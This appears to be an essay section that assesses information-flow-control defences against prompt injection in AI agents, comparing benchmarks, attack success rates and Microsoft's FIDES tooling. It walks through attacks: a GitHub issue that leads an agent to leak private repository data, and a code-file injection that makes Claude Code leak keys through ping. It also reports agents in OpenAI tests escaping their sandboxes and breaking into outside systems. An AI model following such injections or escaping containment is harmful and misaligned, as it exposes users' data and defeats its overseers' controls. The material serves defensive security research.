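WASP is a benchmark for web-browsing agents on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. Its 84 cases combine 21 attacker goals, two ordinary tasks and two ways of presenting the injection. Kolluri and colleagues ran these cases with four models and counted an attack as successful if it diverted the agent, even if the attacker did not achieve the final goal. Attacks diverted the basic agent in 15% to 29% of GitLab cases and 36% to 61% of Reddit cases. None succeeded against PRUDENTIA, which needed no approvals and matched or exceeded the basic agent's completion rate with every model on both sites.

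This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the agent can complete every task without reading anything that other users have written. The user only wants it to post a comment or upvote a post. PRUDENTIA hides all of the other users' text, so the injection never reaches the planner. *Heads of Security* (2026), which tests a different defence on WASP, notes that most elements of the benchmark's pages are fixed parts of the interface that an attacker can't change. An agent can therefore do well by using the buttons and ignoring the content. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks are data-independent and say that FIDES gets similar results. WASP doesn't test how either design would handle a request such as "read the comments on this issue and fix what they complain about".

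### Independent tests on open-ended tasks

In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require an agent to change its plan as it goes. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks do. AgentDyn's tasks cover shopping, GitHub and daily life, and take about seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's. Each also includes a helpful third-party instruction, such as one on a checkout page to log in first, so a defence can't succeed by ignoring every instruction in outside data.

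The undefended GPT-4o agent completed 53% of these tasks, and 38% of attacks against it succeeded. CaMeL, which also relies on information-flow control, stopped every attack but completed no tasks with any of the four main models. With GPT-4o, DRIFT, which sets constraints at the start but can revise them, completed 30%, and Tool Filter completed 8%. The most useful defence was Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, which completed 55% of tasks. Its protection is probabilistic, and 9% of attacks succeeded.

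Li and colleagues did not test FIDES or PRUDENTIA on AgentDyn, and neither would necessarily score zero. CaMeL fixes its plan before it reads any data, whereas FIDES can open a web page and change course. But once FIDES has read an untrusted page, its policy would block a purchase or any other consequential action, so it would probably fail many of these tasks too. PRUDENTIA could ask the user to endorse the page, but Li and colleagues told every agent to finish without asking for confirmation, which would have ruled this out. A fair test of PRUDENTIA would report how many approvals it needed, and that number could be high.

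In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) tested the mechanisms of FIDES, using the version in Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. They ran it with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash, all newer than the models in the Microsoft papers. On Bench-Corp, their own set of 20 multistep corporate scenarios, two FIDES configurations completed 36% to 46% of tasks, and 26% to 35% of attacks succeeded. A control version with open policies completed about 90% of tasks and let through a similar share of attacks. The researchers' own system, also called APPA, completed 87% to 91% of tasks with no successful attacks.

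FIDES's poor results don't contradict the theory behind its guarantees, because the policies in the test did not express several of the rules that Bench-Corp checks, such as sending a document to one exact recipient, performing steps in a certain order or doing something only once. Kravchenko and colleagues built the rival system, the corporate benchmark and the FIDES policies, and they say that the comparison applies only to these configurations. Still, they were following Microsoft's documentation, and an ordinary developer could easily leave similar gaps. The test is better evidence of how hard it is to write policies than of how well FIDES can perform at its best.

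They also explain why they did not use AgentDojo. Its attack templates no longer work on frontier models even without a defence, and its tasks usually end soon after the agent reads the untrusted data, so they rarely show whether the agent can keep working afterwards. The Microsoft results on AgentDojo are therefore a poor measure of how much protection the checks add to a current model. They are still a useful measure of how much the checks limit legitimate work, because the checks block legitimate actions whether or not the model would have resisted an attack.

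In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and Tang (2026) make a different criticism, that FIDES is poor at identifying which data influenced an action. They built 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks and tested how well each system detected flows from untrusted sources to sensitive tools. A FIDES-style baseline scored 0.522 out of 1 on F1, a measure that reflects both missed flows and false alarms, while their own tool, NeuroTaint, scored 0.928. But NeuroTaint examines logs after the agent has acted, while FIDES is meant to block the action. In one of their examples, a poisoned search result causes an agent to send its findings to an attacker's site. The baseline misses this because it looks for known paths between tools and doesn't detect that the search result changed which tool the agent chose. FIDES as Costa and colleagues describe it would treat the whole context as untrusted once the planner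 had read the result, and could refuse the call without identifying its cause.

In another, more convincing example, an agent saves a confidential forecast to its long-term memory and retrieves it days later in a new session. If the memory system hasn't stored the label with the text, the forecast is no longer marked as confidential. The formal model of FIDES attaches labels to stored data, but in a real deployment every database and memory tool would need to preserve them.

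More precise labels could also make the checks less restrictive. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs contributed to a tool call and drops the labels of the rest. On AgentDojo, it removed more unnecessary labels than six of the seven methods it was compared with, by a statistically significant margin. No attack call got past an integrity policy, and it kept the labels on almost all, but not all, of the flows that carried attacks. A system that relied on it would be more flexible, but its deterministic checks would depend on an estimate of which labels to keep.

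## Evidence from current models and products

Newer models already resist AgentDojo's attack templates without any outside defence, which is the strongest case against Costa's emphasis on system-level guarantees. If models keep getting harder to hijack, companies may see little reason to adopt checks that also block legitimate work.

### How often attacks now succeed

Models' resistance to prompt injection has improved quickly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that a single strong attack from the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time against the model, which Anthropic released in late 2025. Attackers with 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time. By July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers with 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude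 Opus 5. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted by Willison (2026), called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet".

OpenAI's figures are also low. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks typed directly into a chat with GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time. But attacks hidden in content that an agent processes, the kind that concerns Costa and colleagues, succeeded 3.77% of the time on average, roughly 75 times as often.

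Results vary widely with the test and the number of attempts. The table adds figures that VentureBeat reported for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and that VentureBeat reported for Opus 4.8 after its release in May:

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 4.7% |
| | | 10 | 33.6% |
| | | 100 | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| | Graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% |
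| | | 200 | 78.6% (57.1% with added safeguards) |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 1 | 7.03% (2.09% with added safeguards) |
| | Gray Swan general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan general test | 15 | 2.0% |

The coding results show the risk of relying on a test in which no attack succeeded. Opus 4.6 withstood 200 attempts in one coding environment, but a few months later an adaptive attacker succeeded against its successor on 7% of single attempts. This is more likely because the second test was harder than because the model was weaker. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in the browser either, but even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of everything an attacker might try, that result would be compatible with attacks working in up to about 2.3% of scenarios, at the usual 95% confidence level.

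Later models have kept or extended these gains. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to that date on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from late September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation it includes. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, so the summer's figures may already understate how well the best models resist prompt injection.

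Opus 5.5 did get worse in one respect. It is more likely than earlier models to obey malicious instructions in text that users paste into their own prompts, according to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026). For example, an employee might paste in a supplier's proposal and ask for a summary without noticing that it contains an instruction to the model.

FIDES might not help here, because the pasted proposal would have the same trusted label as the employee's own request. An application could fix this by detecting pasted text and labelling it as untrusted. Without this step, the labels would leave a gap where the model is also weak.

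### Attackers who can try again

Costa and colleagues can reply that a low rate is not a guarantee. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model resists 99% of malicious emails, an attacker who sends 100 of them has a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, assuming the attempts are independent.

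Real attempts aren't independent, however. For Opus 4.5, which had a 4.7% attack success rate on one attempt, the formula predicts 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Attacks probably succeeded early in some scenarios and almost never in others, so further attempts added less and less. For Opus 5, the formula extrapolates from 2.0% after 15 attempts to about 13% after 100, but the true rate may well be lower.

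But an attacker has advantages that the formula leaves out. Many people use the same model, so an injection that works on one user can be sent to thousands of others. The attacker can also choose the easiest target. In 2025, researchers defeated 12 published probabilistic defences. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December of that year that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

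The reply therefore holds, though with less force than the 63% suggests, and it matters most where a single leak is irreversible.

### The GitHub issue attack

Around mid-2025, researchers demonstrated an attack on coding agents that shows what a label can add. Software teams on GitHub keep their code in repositories, some public and some private, and anyone can open an issue (a bug report or request) in a public one. Microsoft describes the attack in its June 2026 post:

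1. An outsider opens an issue in a company's public repository, asking for information from a private repository to be added as a comment.
2. An employee's agent, which can read both repositories, handles the issue.
3. The agent follows the request, fetches the private information and posts it where anyone can read it.

Every step uses a permission the employee has. With information-flow control, the issue carries the labels "untrusted" and "public". Once the agent reads the private repository, its context becomes untrusted and private, and a rule forbids an agent in that state from posting to a public channel. The agent can still work without interruption when a task involves only public repositories or only private ones.

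The rule stops the leak but not every effect of the injection. If an agent had read only the malicious issue, the outsider could still get it to post a false or embarrassing comment, unless the trusted-action policy also applied.

### Microsoft's experimental releases

Microsoft has made these ideas available to developers through the FIDES module in Agent Framework, which Kravchenko and colleagues tested. Microsoft announced the module on 20 May in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). Developers label their data sources and state what each tool will accept. A tool call that breaks a rule can fail or go to a person for approval.

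The module was experimental at its release. Its approval dialogs were coarse, and its quarantined LLM could answer single queries but not hold a continuing conversation. Microsoft advised developers to skip it for agents that have no privileged tools, since the worst outcome for those agents is a wrong answer.

In June, Microsoft described two further integrations, both made with its subsidiary GitHub. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, enforces information-flow rules if the user turns on a feature flag called FIDES_IFC. The flag covered only selected tools from GitHub's own server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. That server can now attach labels to its results if a developer enables them in the configuration. GitHub's agentic workflows, a separate product, handle labels similarly.

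Microsoft released an open-source gateway that sits between the agent and tools that don't support labels. For each tool on a new server, a developer has to describe the structure of its results, write a function that carries labels from inputs to outputs, and write or choose a policy. Microsoft also wants an agreed standard for carrying labels in MCP, which would spread this work among the people who build tools.

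These releases show that the design fits into ordinary agent software, but they provide much less evidence of demand. Microsoft calls the June work prototypes and invites others to experiment with it. Neither announcement gives a number of users or describes a customer running the checks in production. All of the features are off unless a developer or user turns them on.

### Wrong labels and missing rules

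A defender of better models could reply that Costa's argument also applies to deterministic defences, which fail at some rate because people make mistakes in labels and policies. For example, Microsoft warns that its Agent Framework module treats a tool as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label it. An injection in any web page that such a tool fetches will pass as trusted text, and if the tool searches a customer database, the agent may publish the results.

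Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead. That would be safer, but it would cause more interruptions in agents with only some of their tools labelled. For tools without custom rules, the gateway's designers suggest treating anything from the open internet as untrusted and anything behind a login as private.

A label can be wrong even when it was assigned deliberately. For example, GitHub's server marks files and issues from a private repository as trusted, even if they include text that an employee copied from an outsider.

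Missing rules are just as dangerous. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by Earlence Fernandes, Somesh Jha and others, describes an attack on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The agent asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it could run ping, which tests whether another computer is reachable, without asking. The attacker hid an instruction in a code file to read secret keys and ping an address that contained them. Looking up the address sent the keys to the attacker's server. Information-flow control would have blocked this only if someone had recognised that ping can send data out, which the designers had overlooked.

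The counter-reply is right that deterministic enforcement doesn't make the whole system infallible. Mistakes in rules may even be worse in one way, because an attacker who finds a gap can exploit it every time. But these mistakes are easier to correct, because a developer can check all of an agent's tools for missing labels, whereas nobody can list every sentence that might fool a model. Once the developer closes a gap, rewording the injection won't reopen it.

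According to the position paper, narrowing a policy never permits anything the old policy excluded, as long as the enforcement software works correctly. Training offers no such guarantee, and Opus 5.5, for example, got better at resisting attacks in web pages but worse at resisting those in pasted text.

The two kinds of failure are also a reason to combine the defences, because a robust model is most valuable where somebody has made a mistake in the rules. Suppose, for illustration, that an injection fools the model 2% of the time and that a developer has forgotten to label one tool in 20. If every correctly labelled tool is safe, an attacker who picks a tool at random would succeed about 0.1% of the time, but one who knows about the unlabelled tool would succeed 2% of the time, since the model would be the only defence.

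### Microsoft's layered defences

Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* lists information-flow control as one of ten measures, alongside input classifiers, marking of outside text, monitoring for departures from the agent's plan, short-lived privileges and human review. The guidance tells designers to assume that some injections will succeed and says that no single solution is sufficient. It also warns that layering these measures adds complexity, slows agents and blocks some legitimate actions by mistake.

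Several of the controls Microsoft described in its 2025 account of its own defences are simpler than FIDES. Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to approve the text and send it. Companies can put sensitivity labels on files and prevent Microsoft 365 Copilot from summarising them. Existing sensitivity labels might be a useful starting point for information-flow control, though companies would still need labels for trust.

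More recent product announcements have focused on permissions. On 19 October 2026, Abdo's *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (2026) presented new controls in two commercial Microsoft products, Microsoft 365 E7 and Project Perception. Kovacs's *Microsoft Targets Rogue AI Agents With Dynamic Permissions, Risk Scoring* (2026) reports that the controls grant access for each task and tighten it as an agent's estimated risk rises. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (2026), a company could stop an agent partway through a task from changing data, while still letting it read. Bishop's *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents* (2026) notes that the controls can also require a person to intervene or shut the agent down.

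This is least privilege that changes as the agent works. In the GitHub case, removing the agent's write access would have prevented the public comment, but only if the risk score had risen before the agent posted it. Information-flow control would react to the labels, whether or not the agent's behaviour looked suspicious. Read-only access also leaves some leaks open, such as the image-link attack, which needs no permission to change anything. But risk scoring might catch an agent that behaves strangely with only trusted data in its context, a case that integrity labels miss.

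### Treating the model as untrusted

The position paper supports Costa's view from outside Microsoft. Its contributors work at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and Gray Swan AI, whose tests show how much models have improved. They agree that robust models are useful but insufficient, that software outside the model must check its actions, and that information-flow control should be one of the main mechanisms. They also favour combining endorsement with planning that takes labels into account, which matches PRUDENTIA's approach.

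Researchers reviewed 11 real attacks on agents and classified all of them as failures of secure information flow. Six also violated least privilege. This suggests that controlling where data goes deserves the emphasis Costa gives it, though the researchers chose the attacks themselves and classified them after the fact. It is also easier to say that a principle would have prevented an attack than to build a product that applies the principle without breaking anything.

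The FIDES threat model, from Costa and colleagues, assumes that nobody has tampered with the model, while the position paper makes no assumption about the model's behaviour and allows that it may have a hidden backdoor or goals of its own. The position paper also treats the model as a possible attacker of the software that enforces the rules. Similarly, an operating system has to stay secure whatever requests its programs make.

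During recent internal tests at OpenAI, with some of the models' safeguards turned off, agents in separate sandboxes communicated and got around network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software packages. They broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, all without direction from an outside attacker.

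An integrity label might not have helped here, because the agents didn't need untrusted text to start misbehaving. Containing them securely would have required checking everything they could reach, including what the package service did for them.

Some critics conclude from such incidents that capable models will eventually escape any containment. The position paper argues instead that the containment failed because its builders applied the principles incompletely. That explanation is fair in this case, but it isn't strong evidence that complete protection is achievable, because almost any breach can be blamed on an incomplete defence afterwards.

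The paper is more cautious about writing the policies. A smartphone app has a fairly fixed purpose, so its developer can choose permissions in advance. An agent gets a new purpose with every request, and may discover what the task requires only while doing it. If a user writes "sort out my trip to Lisbon, but don't share anything sensitive", somebody has to decide which sites the agent may pay and what counts as sensitive. The software that enforces the rules also receives only low-level actions, such as a command or a web request, and may be unable to determine which of them shares the user's itinerary.

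A language model could translate the request into formal rules for ordinary software to enforce reliably. But the translation might be wrong, and an attacker might influence it. Checking the translation is difficult because the request is ambiguous. The position paper calls for translators with a known limit on how far their rules can depart from what the user meant, and treats this as an open research problem.

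FIDES avoids much of the problem by using rules that don't depend on the task. The rule "no consequential action after reading untrusted data" applies in the same way to a trip to Lisbon and a bank payment, so the software doesn't have to work out what the user wants. However, such simple rules also block legitimate work.
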